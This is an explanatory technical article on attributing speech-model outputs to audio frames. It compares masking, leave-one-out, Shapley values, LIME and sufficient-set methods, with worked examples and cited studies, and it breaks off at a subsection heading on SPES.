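# Frame-Level Attribution in Speech Recognition and Speech Emotion Recognition

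## Speech models and the question attribution asks

Frame-level attribution explains one output of a speech model, such as a transcribed word or the label "angry", by giving each short slice of the audio, called a frame, a number for how much it contributed. A frame usually lasts 10 to 25 milliseconds, while the average word in natural English conversation lasts about 250 milliseconds (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). Researchers first developed attribution for images, where it scores pixels, and then adapted it to text, where it scores words. Speech has no such obvious pieces to score, which causes much of the difficulty in applying attribution to it.

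A developer whose transcription system keeps getting a surname wrong would want these numbers to find which stretch of sound leads to the error. In *Explainability for Speech Models*, Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) name finding the causes of errors and unexpected behaviour as a main use of attribution. One such cause is a shortcut, a cue that happens to accompany the right label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task, like the hum of one recording room. If a company scores its call-centre staff on how friendly they sound, an employee or an auditor may also ask what in the recording produced a low score. Fucci and colleagues link this demand to European law, in particular the "right to explanation" in the General Data Protection Regulation.

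### One second of speech inside a model

A microphone registers changes in air pressure, and a recorder working at 16 kHz measures them 16,000 times a second. The resulting list of numbers, called samples, is the waveform. A single sample means very little, because any property of speech that a person would recognise appears only across many samples. Pitch, for instance, is a listener's perception of how fast the vocal folds open and close. The textbook chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* analyses a vowel in which they do so 258 times a second. At 16 kHz, one such cycle spans about 62 samples.

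Many models therefore start from a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. To compute one, software cuts the waveform into windows of 25 milliseconds (400 samples), starting a new window every 10 milliseconds (160 samples). A Fourier transform splits each window into its component frequencies. The software adds up the energy in each of a set of bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing, and takes the logarithm of each sum. Whisper, the OpenAI transcription model introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), uses 80 such bands. One second of speech becomes about 100 frames of 80 numbers each. Neighbouring frames share 15 of their 25 milliseconds, so a click lasting one millisecond appears in two or three frames.

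The encoder is a neural network that then converts its input into a sequence of vectors for the rest of the model to use. Each time step in this sequence is an encoder frame. The encoder in *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) takes the raw waveform instead of a spectrogram. It passes the waveform through seven convolutional layers, which slide small filters along the signal and together shorten it by a factor of 320. This produces one vector every 20 milliseconds, and each vector depends on 25 milliseconds of audio. One second of audio yields 49 vectors rather than 50 because the last window has to fit inside the recording. Whisper also has a 20-millisecond step, because one of its filters moves two spectrogram frames at a time and so reduces the 3,000 frames of its 30-second input to 1,500.

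| Representation of one second | Time steps | Audio behind one step | Numbers per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 16,000 | a single instant | 1 |
| Spectrogram (Whisper) | about 100 | 25 ms | 80 |
| wav2vec 2.0 after the convolutional layers | 49 | 25 ms | 512 |
| wav2vec 2.0 (base size) after the Transformer | 49 | up to the whole recording | 768 |

The last row needs care because, after the convolutional layers, both models pass the sequence through a Transformer, a network in which every time step can draw on every other. The encoder frame at the half-second mark may therefore carry information from both the first and last syllables. A score for a vector entering the Transformer refers to a known 25 milliseconds of sound, but tying a score for an output vector to such an interval requires further argument, even though both kinds of score look the same on a time axis.

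### The outputs to explain

Speech models produce their outputs in different ways, and an attribution has to explain one specific number. Transcription models commonly use one of two designs.

In connectionist temporal classification, or CTC, the model gives every encoder frame a label. Graves, Fernández and colleagues (2006), in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*, let this label be either a letter (or speech sound) or a "blank", which stands for no label. A simple rule turns the labels into a transcript: merge repeated letters, then delete the blanks. Jurafsky and Martin use the word "dinner". If the labels run d, i, n, n, e, r, merging produces "diner", so the model has to put a blank between the two n's. Many different sequences of labels collapse to the same word, and the probability of a transcript Y given the audio X adds them all up:

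P(Y | X) = Σ P(A | X), over every label sequence A that collapses to Y

P(A | X) = p(a₁ | X) · p(a₂ | X) · … · p(a_T | X)

Here a₁ to a_T are the labels of the T encoder frames. Attribution can measure contributions to p("n") at a single encoder frame or to the probability of the whole transcript, and the two results need not agree. Graves and colleagues observed that trained CTC networks tend to produce brief spikes of confident labels with blanks between them. The encoder frame labelled "n" therefore need not span the whole sound [n], which may continue for several more frames.

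The other design, used by Whisper, adds a decoder, a second network that writes the transcript one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The probability of token yᵢ is p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, X), so it depends on both the audio and the tokens already produced. After "thank you very", for example, the token "much" is likely even if the recording provides little evidence for it. Radford and colleagues encouraged this kind of dependence by sometimes supplying the transcript of the audio before the current segment during training, hoping that the model would learn to resolve unclear audio from context. In the CTC product formula, each label's probability depends on the audio alone, but practitioners often add a separate language model when they pick the final transcript, which reintroduces the influence of text. Language models that take audio as input also write token by token, and their output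 depends on a written prompt as well.

The usual measure of a transcript's quality is the word error rate:

word error rate = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct transcript

Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a telephone call in which a system makes six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion against a correct transcript of 13 words, for a word error rate of 76.9%. Insertions can push the rate above 100%. The measure treats all words alike, and it counts harmless formatting differences as errors unless someone standardises both transcripts first. Radford and colleagues found that standardising cut the rate by up to half on some datasets. These problems also affect any use of a change in word error rate to judge how much a piece of audio mattered.

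In emotion recognition, the label belongs to the whole utterance, so the model has to pool its encoder frames into one vector, either by averaging them or by using learned weights. A final layer converts that vector into probabilities for a few categories such as angry, happy, sad and neutral. *Emotion Recognition from Speech Using Wav2vec 2.0 Embeddings* (2021) describes a system of this general kind built on wav2vec 2.0 features. Other systems return numbers instead of a category, usually valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how calm or agitated the speaker is). Anger, for example, combines low valence with high arousal. Attributions for valence and arousal can differ for the same utterance, so it matters which one a published heat map explains. Unlike a transcribed word, an emotion label may not correspond to any particular stretch of speech.

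### Relevance scores

An attribution is a procedure that takes a model, an input and one output value, and returns a relevance score for each part of the input. For a recording with T frames, it returns r₁, …, r_T. Most methods produce signed scores, where a positive score means that the frame raised the output value and a negative score means that it lowered it. Saying that a frame "contributed" also implies a comparison with what would have happened without it. This comparison requires a replacement for the frame, called the reference input, which might be silence, noise or average energy.

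Forty-nine scores on a time axis are hard to interpret without knowing when the speaker said each word. Analysts usually find this out by forced alignment, which automatically matches a known transcript to the audio and gives start and end times for words and phones (individual speech sounds). An aligner needs at least an acoustic model and a pronunciation dictionary. McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues (2026), in *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026*, report mean boundary errors below 15 milliseconds for the most widely used tool, on English, Japanese and Korean speech. That average is less than one encoder frame, but a short consonant may last only two or three frames, so scores at the edges of phones call for some caution. CTC models can also supply word times, but McAuliffe and colleagues point out that they are trained only to produce the right string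 of letters, regardless of timing.

If the aligner places the word "fine" between 0.42 and 0.78 seconds, the word covers about 18 encoder frames. The analyst can treat these frames as one segment and sum or average their scores to get its relevance. Summing favours long words, and averaging can hide a short peak. The aligner will align whatever transcript it is given, even a wrong one, so the analyst should choose deliberately between the correct transcript and the model's output. If the model wrote "five" where the speaker said "fine", aligning the correct transcript shows where the speaker said "fine", which is probably what the analyst needs to trace the error.

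### Words, voice and preceding text

If someone says "I'm fine" through clenched teeth, an emotion classifier might return "angry" with a high relevance score on "fine". *Post-hoc Disentanglement of Textual and Acoustic Features in Pre-trained Speech Encoders* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2024) uses the same phrase as an example of words that fit almost any emotion, depending on how a person says them. "I'm so happy", by contrast, names the emotion.

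Textual information is what the speaker said, or everything in the audio that a transcript could record. Acoustic information is how the speaker said it, in pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality. Both occupy the same frames. Within a single 25-millisecond frame of the vowel in "fine", the position of the tongue and lips strengthens the frequencies that identify the vowel, while the vocal folds set the pitch and the force of the breath affects the loudness. The encoder mixes the two kinds of information further, because pre-trained speech models have no separate dimensions in their vectors for pitch, loudness, syntax or meaning, as Mohebbi and colleagues explain.

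The high score on "fine" is therefore consistent with two explanations. The classifier may rely on the word, because people in the training recordings often said "fine" during quarrels. It would then also tend to label a cheerful "I'm fine" as angry. Or it may rely on the loud, tense voice, in which case it would also label "pass the salt" as angry when spoken in that tone. A relevance score assigned only to a point in time can't distinguish between these explanations. That requires either a method that separates information about words from information about tone inside the model, or an experiment that changes one and keeps the other fixed.

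The border between textual and acoustic information is not perfectly sharp either. Fucci and colleagues note that pitch distinguishes words in tonal languages, so some of the pitch in those languages is textual. They also compare "You got the joke right" with "You got the joke, right?", where pauses and intonation change the meaning. A transcript records that difference only if it includes punctuation, so what counts as textual depends partly on the transcript's conventions.

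Preceding text is different from textual information. When a decoder has written "I'm" and goes on to write "fine", the textual information is in the recorded sound of the word "fine", while the preceding text is the token "I'm", which is part of the model's own output. Only the recording has frames to score. If the frames of "fine" get low scores for the token "fine", the audio may have been unclear, or the preceding text may have made the token likely anyway.

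### Faithfulness, plausibility and reliability

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives what have become the standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Relevance scores are therefore faithful to the extent that they match what the output depends on, and plausible to the extent that they match what people expect to matter. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that looks sensible but does not reflect the model's reasoning. They suggest that this may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to doubt the explanation.

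They also argue that human raters cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to rate an explanation would not need one. They want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and so will be wrong for some inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and adds a requirement that applies equally to speech, that an explanation be tested with a check it could fail.

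An emotion classifier might detect anger by the hiss of the microphone that actors used to record the angry lines. A heat map that consistently marks the shouted words would then be plausible and reliable but not faithful. One that consistently marks the hiss would be both faithful and reliable, though most listeners would find it implausible. The second map is more useful to someone checking whether the classifier relies on shortcuts.

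In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) take the notion of reliability from psychometrics, where a measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated under similar conditions. Attributions can be unreliable even when they are faithful and plausible. If a classifier is trained twice from different random starting points, one copy may come to depend on a raised voice in the first word and the other on a tense voice in the last. Two faithful, plausible maps will then disagree. Whether that counts against the attribution method depends on what one accepts as "similar conditions". Shen and colleagues assume that copies which start from the same pre-trained model and reach the same high accuracy use comparable features, so they take the disagreement to come from the method.

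## Masking parts of the audio and measuring the change

The most direct way to find out whether a piece of audio matters to a model is to remove it, run the model again and see how much the output changes. This requires no access to the model's internals, so it works even on a commercial transcription service that returns only text. The analyst must first choose which output number to measure, how large a piece to remove at a time, and what to put in its place. Each choice can change the resulting scores, sometimes by a lot.

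### The score to explain

For a classifier, the obvious quantity to measure is the probability of the label. Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023) use it for spoken commands and emotions in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*. A relevance of 0.25 means that masking the segment lowered the probability by 25 percentage points.

A change in probability is easy to interpret, but near 0 and 1 it can be tiny even when the odds change a lot. Suppose masking one word lowers the probability of "angry" from 0.999 to 0.99. The probability drops by only 0.009, but the odds fall by a factor of about ten. The same tenfold fall would lower a probability of 0.5 to 0.09. The logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), drops by about 2.3 in both cases, so it can show differences between words that are hard to see in the probabilities of a very confident classifier.

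"Logit" also means the raw number that a network computes for each option before converting these numbers into probabilities. *TRACE* (2026), a study of language models that take audio as input, uses these raw logits. For a yes-or-no question, it adds up the changes in the logits of "Yes", "yes" and other affirmative tokens, since a model can give the same answer in several ways. One drawback is that a raw logit can fall while the answer becomes more probable, if the logits of competing answers fall further.

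Some transcription systems return only text, so Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, use a score of 1 if a given phoneme (a speech sound) still appears in the output after masking, and 0 if it does not. This score is coarse because it shows no effect when masking cuts the phoneme's probability from, say, 0.9 to 0.6 but the phoneme still appears.

Finer scores are possible when a transcription model exposes its probabilities. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) uses SPES, a masking method for models that write token by token, and measures how much masking changes the whole probability distribution over the next token. Because this measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is never negative, it can't distinguish audio that supported the token from audio that counted against it. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) instead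 scores the chosen word relative to a specified alternative. This is probably the right comparison for a developer whose system wrote "five" when the speaker said "fine".

### The unit to mask

A three-second recording has 48,000 samples, and masking just one will rarely change an output measurably. Shen and colleagues settled on 10 milliseconds as the shortest waveform masks that were practical for them to compute. Because the 25-millisecond spectrogram windows overlap, a 10-millisecond mask covers only part of each of three or four frames. Blanking exactly one frame requires editing the spectrogram.

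Masking larger units has larger effects. Fixed windows of 50 to 100 milliseconds are simple to produce but cut across speech sounds. Phones and words are easier to interpret, but they require an alignment, and any alignment errors carry over into the scores. Another option is to mask encoder frames, as *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) does for several models to compare the contributions of sound and lip movements in speech recognition. However, setting one encoder frame to zero leaves traces of the same sound in neighbouring frames.

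Fucci and colleagues argue against choosing words as the unit in advance, because nobody has established whether transcription models rely on stretches of audio shorter or longer than a word. Masking only whole words can't settle that question. They recommend scoring the smallest available units, then adding up their scores to get a score for each phone or word.

Small masks have small, noisy effects, and adding up noisy scores does not necessarily produce a good one. Shen and colleagues found that, on spoken commands, masking whole words gave much more repeatable scores than summarising fine-grained ones. Fucci and colleagues are right about what we would like to know, but their advice is hard to follow with masking methods.

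The audio representation being masked limits what an attribution can reveal. Masking a waveform can only locate relevance in time, while masking a spectrogram can also separate frequencies, for example a low hum from the hiss of an "s" at the same moment. Some older recognisers take mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compact summary of the spectrum, and scores for these are hard to relate to anything a person can hear. Fucci and colleagues criticise earlier work for masking the waveform when the recognisers took spectrograms or cepstral coefficients as input, because the resulting explanations leave out frequency.

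### The reference input

Most people mask a segment by replacing it, usually with zeros, rather than cutting it out, which would shorten the recording and join sounds that were never next to each other. Zeros are silence in a waveform but may not be in a log spectrogram, where values can run from negative to positive. Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, warn that a zero can make a quiet region louder. A paper that reports "masking with zeros" should therefore specify whether the zeros were placed in the waveform or the spectrogram.

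Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*, argue that audio has a neutral filling for masked parts because frequencies can simply be removed from a sound, whereas masking an image requires a colour. This makes the edited input less likely to be unlike anything in the training data. Later that year, in *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me* (2026), they more cautiously treat all such edits as falling outside the training distribution.

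The evidence suggests that classifiers respond to the filling used to mask audio as a sound in its own right. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, replaced entire clips with zeros, with the average energy in each frequency, or with noise, and ran three classifiers of everyday sounds on the results. With zeros, two classifiers ranked "silence" first and the third ranked "music" first. With average energy, one classifier labelled 857 of 1,100 clips "mains hum". Noise mostly produced labels such as "white noise" and "static".

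García-Peguinho and colleagues then masked only parts of each clip and tracked all 527 class scores at once. The scores moved partly sideways from the straight line between their values for the original clip and their values for the fully masked one. The sideways part measured 41% to 77% of the movement's total length, depending on the classifier and the filling, whereas one might expect no sideways movement if masking only removed evidence. An attribution that follows a single class does not capture this sideways part. The classifiers were not speech models, so the percentages may not apply to speech models.

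In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran Whisper large-v3 on audio without speech. The model produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone and 89.9% of 1,168 non-speech sounds. A masked recording differs from these clips because it still has speech around the gap, but filling the gap with silence or noise could still add words as well as remove them. Scoring masks by word error rate would then count the invented words as evidence that the masked audio mattered.

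The choice of filling also changes which segments rank as most relevant. In 2020, Mishra and colleagues tried five fillings on a network that detects singing. They divided each excerpt into ten segments and listed the three most relevant under each filling. In six of their eight example excerpts, no segment was listed under all five fillings. To choose between the fillings, they built 656 excerpts in which exactly three of the ten segments contained singing. Filling with the excerpt's average value identified exactly those three in 34% of cases, compared with 24% for zeros, 18% for noise, 7% for the excerpt's lowest value, and 0.8% for random guessing.

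That is decent evidence for filling masked segments with average energy, but the test assumes the detector relies on the segments with singing in them. A filling therefore scores well when the explanations it produces look plausible. If the network had picked up some shortcut in the accompaniment, a filling that correctly exposed it would have scored badly.

*Dr. SHAP-AV* defends zeros by arguing that using the same filling for all models keeps comparisons between them fair. This is reasonable when the models respond to zeros in similar ways, but training can change the response. García-Peguinho and colleagues compared two versions of one network, one trained with SpecAugment, which blanks random stretches and bands of the spectrogram, and one trained without it. When most of the clip was zeros, the version trained with SpecAugment showed far less sideways movement. It therefore makes sense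 to choose a filling that resembles gaps in the model's training data, and then to repeat the attribution with a second filling. If the top segment changes, the first ranking partly reflected the model's response to the filling.

### Leaving out one segment at a time

With these choices made, the simplest method is leave-one-out. Pastor and colleagues define the relevance of segment xᵢ as

r(xᵢ) = f(x) − f(x \ xᵢ)

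where f(x) is the model's output for the full audio and f(x \ xᵢ) is its output with that segment masked. Suppose someone says "Leave me alone" and a classifier returns "angry". The numbers here are invented:

| Audio | Probability of "angry" | Relevance of the masked word |
|---|---|---|
| Full recording | 0.90 | |
| "leave" masked | 0.70 | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |
| "me" masked | 0.92 | 0.90 − 0.92 = −0.02 |
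| "alone" masked | 0.45 | 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45 |

"Alone" matters most, and "me" counts very slightly against the label. The 0.45 could still come from either the word or the voice. Pastor and colleagues also change pitch and tempo to examine the voice separately.

Real scores are less tidy. For the command "Turn up the bedroom heat", Pastor and colleagues explain three outputs of a wav2vec 2.0 classifier, which has to identify an action, an object and a location:

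| Output | Turn | up | the | bedroom | heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| action: increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
| location: bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

Pastor and colleagues call this explanation plausible, and the largest score in each row falls on the expected word. But for the action "increase", "the" scores slightly higher than "turn". This may be because the end of "up" runs into "the" or because the sudden gap disturbs the model, but the scores don't distinguish between these causes.

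The scores in the first row also add up to 1.215, even though a probability can't fall by more than 1. This happens because leave-one-out counts shared contributions more than once. If the prediction depends on "turn" and "up" together, masking either one removes the effect of both, so each word's score is the full loss. Leave-one-out scores are therefore not shares of the output, and presenting them as percentages is a mistake.

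### Redundant cues and Shapley values

The opposite error, in which masking gives zero relevance to audio that determines the label, is worse. Suppose an angry speaker shouts both words of "Get out", and either word alone is enough for the classifier to return "angry". Let the output be 1 if the classifier returns "angry" and 0 otherwise. With "get" masked, "out" still produces the label, so the relevance of "get" is 1 − 1 = 0. The same calculation gives 0 for "out", although the label depends only on these two words.

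Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this result. The calculation starts with every segment masked, restores the segments one at a time, and credits each segment with the change in output when it returns. It then averages each segment's credits over all possible orders. If "get" returns first, the output goes from 0 to 1, so "get" receives 1 and "out", which adds nothing, receives 0. If "out" returns first, the credits swap, so each word averages 0.5.

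For n segments the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of segments that does not include i, and v(S) is the output when only the segments in S are audible. The fraction is the share of orders in which the segments in S, and no others, return before i.

*Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) lists four properties that Shapley values guarantee. Symmetry means that segments that contribute equally in every combination get equal scores. The dummy property means that a segment that never changes the output gets zero. Additivity means that the scores for the sum of two outputs are the sums of the separate scores. Efficiency means that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the full audio and the output with everything masked, so Shapley values, unlike leave-one-out scores,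 can serve as shares of that difference.

Shapley values have a blind spot of their own, which appears if the classifier needs both shouts to return "angry":

| What the label depends on | Leave-one-out | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Either segment is enough | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Both segments are necessary | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Only the first segment matters | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

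Shapley values alone don't show whether the two shouts can substitute for each other or only have an effect together. Leave-one-out scores distinguish these cases and take very little compute, so it makes sense to calculate both.

Redundant cues are a particular problem in emotion recognition. An angry voice may be loud and tense throughout, so masking one word leaves the same evidence in all the others, whereas a command such as "turn up the heat" depends on a few specific words. Shen and colleagues suspect that speaker and gender recognition also involve redundant cues of this kind.

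Pastor and colleagues report a similar result for emotion. They kept only the highest-scoring words and masked the rest. The probability of the predicted label fell by 0.31 on average for emotion, but by only 0.07 to 0.16 for commands, which suggests that the low-scoring words also carried emotional evidence. Near-zero leave-one-out scores for an emotion label therefore don't prove that the model ignores the speech. Shapley values do assign the credit, but they may divide it among many words. Ten equally angry words get 0.1 each, and differences between their scores may be mostly noise.

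For n segments, the exact calculation requires the model's output for every combination, or 2ⁿ queries. In practice, researchers sample a limited number of orders in which to mask the segments. *TRACE* masks small windows of the waveform one after another until the whole waveform is masked, then restores them, and averages the changes in the logits.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, takes another route to the same kind of score. It approximates the model's behaviour around one recording with a simple linear formula, then uses the coefficients of that formula as relevance scores. It works as follows:

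1. Divide the recording into d segments and draw many random masks. Each mask is a list of ones and zeros, so (1, 0, 1) keeps the first and third segments and masks the second.
2. Apply each mask to the audio, run the model and record the output f(z).
3. Give each masked copy a weight π(z) that grows with its similarity to the original recording.
4. Find the numbers w₀, w₁, …, w_d that minimise Σ π(z) · [f(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d)]².

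The coefficient w₁ is then the relevance score of the first segment. It estimates how much the output rises, on average, when that segment is audible.

The weights in step 3 can change the coefficients considerably, so two people can run LIME on the same recording and get different results only because their software defines similarity differently. In the example of the two shouts, either of which is enough, giving all four possible masks equal weight produces coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 in the best linear fit, the same as the Shapley values. If almost all the weight goes to copies with at most one segment masked, the coefficients approach 0 and 0, as in leave-one-out. KernelSHAP uses the same linear fit with weights chosen so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

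Random masks also introduce random error. Mishra and colleagues ran LIME five times on each excerpt and counted the different segments that appeared across the five top-three lists, so perfect agreement would give three. They needed at least 50,000 masks to bring the median down to four. Ten segments allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different masks, so the model was run on each one about fifty times on average. Running each mask once would have removed the sampling error with about a fiftieth of the computation. For a short utterance divided into words, random sampling has little advantage over running every mask.

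### The TIMIT phoneme study

Wu and colleagues tested whether LIME locates the right sounds using TIMIT, an English corpus in which linguists marked the start and end of every speech sound by hand. They took recordings of 630 speakers saying the same sentence and transcribed them into phonemes with a recogniser built in Kaldi, a toolkit that predates today's large speech models. For each phoneme in the output, LIME ranked the segments of the recording, and the researchers checked how high the hand-marked segment ranked.

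The comparison covered three versions of LIME. Plain LIME masks random segments anywhere in the recording. The second version slides a window along the recording and masks only segments inside it, because a distant sound is unlikely to affect the phoneme in question. The third also masks only nearby segments, but it uses equal segments of 70 milliseconds instead of the linguists' segments, which average 78 milliseconds.

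| Version | True segment ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LIME | 40% | 62% | 67% |
| Local masks, hand-marked segments | 49% | 76% | 83% |
| Local masks, 70 ms windows | 86% | 96% | 97% |
| Random ranking | 0–3% | 6–12% | 13–16% |

All three versions did far better than chance. Local masks helped, as one would expect, since they use fewer queries on distant sounds. The jump from 49% to 86% should be read with more caution. Nearly 40% of the hand-marked segments overlap more than one 70-millisecond window, and Wu and colleagues count a success if any of these windows ranks high enough. Such a phoneme usually has two chances in the third version but only one in the second. They acknowledge that this makes high scores easier to reach.

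The overlap rule probably doesn't explain the whole difference. It can only help the 40% of phonemes that have several windows, and about half of those should have been successes already, so it could add at most roughly 20 of the observed 37 percentage points. Fixed windows also have an advantage for very short sounds, such as the burst of a "d". The sound takes up only part of a 70-millisecond window, so the mask also removes some of its surroundings. This makes the effect on the output larger and easier to detect, but the location less precise.

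The test also assumes that the recogniser identifies each phoneme from its own stretch of sound. Neighbouring sounds carry information too, because the tongue and lips move towards the next sound before it begins. Some of plain LIME's "failures" may therefore be correct, because the recogniser did use a neighbouring sound. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the study measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, though the two should be close on this task. Wu and colleagues doubt that the test would extend to full transcription, where a language model and long-range context also affect each word and nobody can mark the true segment by hand.

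In one example, the recogniser often replaced the vowel "er" with "uw", which could happen at two places in the sentence. Relevance scores for the women's recordings clustered around the first place, where 64% of the women's "er"-to-"uw" errors occurred, compared with 47% of the men's. A developer could use this result to collect more training data for that specific context.

### Searching for frames that are enough

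Ranking frames by itself doesn't show how many of them the model needs. In *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023) therefore look for a minimal set of frames that still produces the same transcription when the rest of the audio is silenced. Each frame is 512 samples, or 32 milliseconds, long. They rank the frames, then restore them to a silent recording, starting with the highest-ranked, until the system produces the original transcription again.

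They ranked the frames in three ways. The first is LIME. The second comes from software testing, where engineers find faulty lines of code by comparing the tests that pass with those that fail. Here each test is a masked copy of the recording, and a frame's rank depends on how often the transcript was preserved when the frame was audible and when it was masked. The third gives each block of audio a responsibility of 1 / (1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other blocks that must be masked before masking this one changes the transcript. In the example of the two shouts, each has a responsibility of 0.5 if either is enough and 1 if both are necessary, so responsibility distinguishes two cases that Shapley values do not.

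The experiment covered 100 recordings and three recognisers (Google's service, Sphinx and DeepSpeech), with 100 masked copies per recording. When the researchers required exactly the same transcript, the responsibility method kept 92% of the frames on average, which did little to show which parts of the recording mattered. When they accepted any transcript with a roughly similar meaning, the software-testing method, which they consider the best compromise, needed 56% of the frames. The sets of frames it selected for different recognisers agreed on 74% of frames, but two random sets of that size would agree on around 56%.

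These sets are also only approximately minimal, because restoring frames in a fixed order can include some that later prove unnecessary. In their work on frequencies, Kelly and Chockler point out that adding audio does not always strengthen a label. A classifier may return "angry" with 20 components, "sad" with 21 and "angry" again with 25, so a search that stops at the first success may have found a set that produces the label only by chance. Their tool, FreqReX, requires the label to persist through five further steps and the model's confidence to reach at least half its original value. It also distinguishes sufficient sets from necessary ones, which they define as sufficient sets whose removal also changes the label.

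FreqReX splits the whole recording into frequencies, so its results have no position in time and can't replace frame scores. They do show how specific a sufficient set is to one model. Kelly and Chockler extracted sufficient signals for five emotion classifiers, with accuracies of 82% to 91% on acted English speech, and ran each signal through the other four. On average, the others returned the same emotion for only 11% to 25% of the signals, depending on which classifier the signals came from. A recording usually has several sufficient sets and the search returns only one, so it would be wrong to call that set "the angry part" of the recording.

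### Frequency bands in emotion recognition

*Exploring Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Speech Emotion Recognition with Distribution-Shift* (Hjuler, Clemmensen and Das, 2025) describes EmoLIME as the first use of LIME for speech emotion. EmoLIME also masks frequencies instead of time. It divides 0 to 8 kHz into eight equal bands and uses the probability of the emotion as its score. Hjuler and colleagues applied it to two classifiers, one with hand-designed acoustic features and one with wav2vec 2.0 features, on three collections of acted speech in German and English.

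For the wav2vec 2.0 classifier, bands below 3 kHz contributed most to "angry" and "sad". Higher bands contributed more in happy and angry speech than in sad and neutral speech. Hjuler and colleagues say this matches the intuition that low pitch goes with anger and sadness and high pitch with happiness. But by their own figures, the pitch of an adult voice lies roughly between 90 and 255 Hz, entirely within the lowest band. That band also contains much of what distinguishes vowels. Weights for bands 1 kHz wide describe how energy is distributed across the spectrum and can't isolate pitch.

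The band weights also depended on the recordings. Hjuler and colleagues tested whether two sets of weights could come from the same distribution. They found no significant difference in 8 of 12 comparisons between the two classifiers on the same data, but in only 9 of 24 comparisons between datasets for the same classifier. With only ten utterances per emotion, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of agreement. The differences between datasets are more informative, and are a reason not to generalise from one corpus of actors to how a classifier recognises anger.

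### Cost in model queries

Each masked copy requires a query to the model, so the number of queries largely determines which method and unit are practical. The table compares an utterance of ten words with one second of audio divided into 49 encoder-sized steps.

| Method | Queries for n segments | 10 words | 49 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 11 | 50 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | 1,024 | about 563 trillion |
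| Sampled Shapley values | about 2n per order | 20 per order | 98 per order |
| LIME | one per mask | 1,024 covers every mask | thousands |
| Sufficient set, as in Wu and colleagues | 100, plus up to n | up to 110 | up to 149 |

At a hundred queries a second, computing exact Shapley values takes about ten seconds for the ten words and about 180,000 years for the 49 steps. For short utterances and word-sized segments, an analyst can therefore compute exact values instead of sampling. For finer units, the analyst must choose between leave-one-out, which misses redundant cues, and sampled scores, whose random error shows up only when the whole procedure is repeated.

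## Explaining each transcribed token

A transcription model with a decoder makes a separate prediction for every token, so a single relevance map for "So what was the next step?" would mix seven explanations. The hiss at the start of "so" matters for the first token but probably not for "step", and the question mark has no sound of its own. The analyst therefore needs one map per token. Earlier tokens also influence each prediction, so each explanation includes scores for them as well as for regions of the recording.

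### Holding the preceding text fixed

Earlier work did not separate these two influences. In *Directly comparing the listening strategies of humans and machines* (2021), Trinh and Mandel used a technique called Bubble Noise. They added loud noise to a sentence, except in randomly placed "bubbles" of the spectrogram up to 350 milliseconds wide, where the noise was much quieter. Over hundreds of mixtures, they correlated how audible each point of the spectrogram was with whether a person or a recogniser got a given word right. They tuned the noise so that roughly half the answers were correct, because the correlation needs both right and wrong answers.

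In one experiment, people chose from eight sentences, only one of which contained "green". Anyone who heard "green" could infer the rest of the sentence, and the sound of "green" appeared in the maps of the other words.

When a transcription model predicts each token partly from the preceding text, masking audio can also affect later tokens by changing that text. If masking "green" makes the model write "red", a later error could come from the missing audio or from the wrong word. A dropped word also shifts the positions of later tokens, so the fifth token of the new transcript may not correspond to the fifth token of the old one.

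To measure the influence of the audio on each token, the analyst masks the audio but feeds the decoder the original tokens, which is called teacher forcing. Any change in the next token's probabilities must then come from the change in the audio. Teacher forcing also saves computation, because the decoder can process all positions at once and a single masked recording can be used for every token. To measure the influence of the preceding text, the analyst leaves the audio intact and masks earlier tokens.

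Because of this separation, the audio map gives the sound of "green" no relevance for a later word if the sound helps only because the model wrote "green". That relevance goes to the token.

### How SPES computes the two maps

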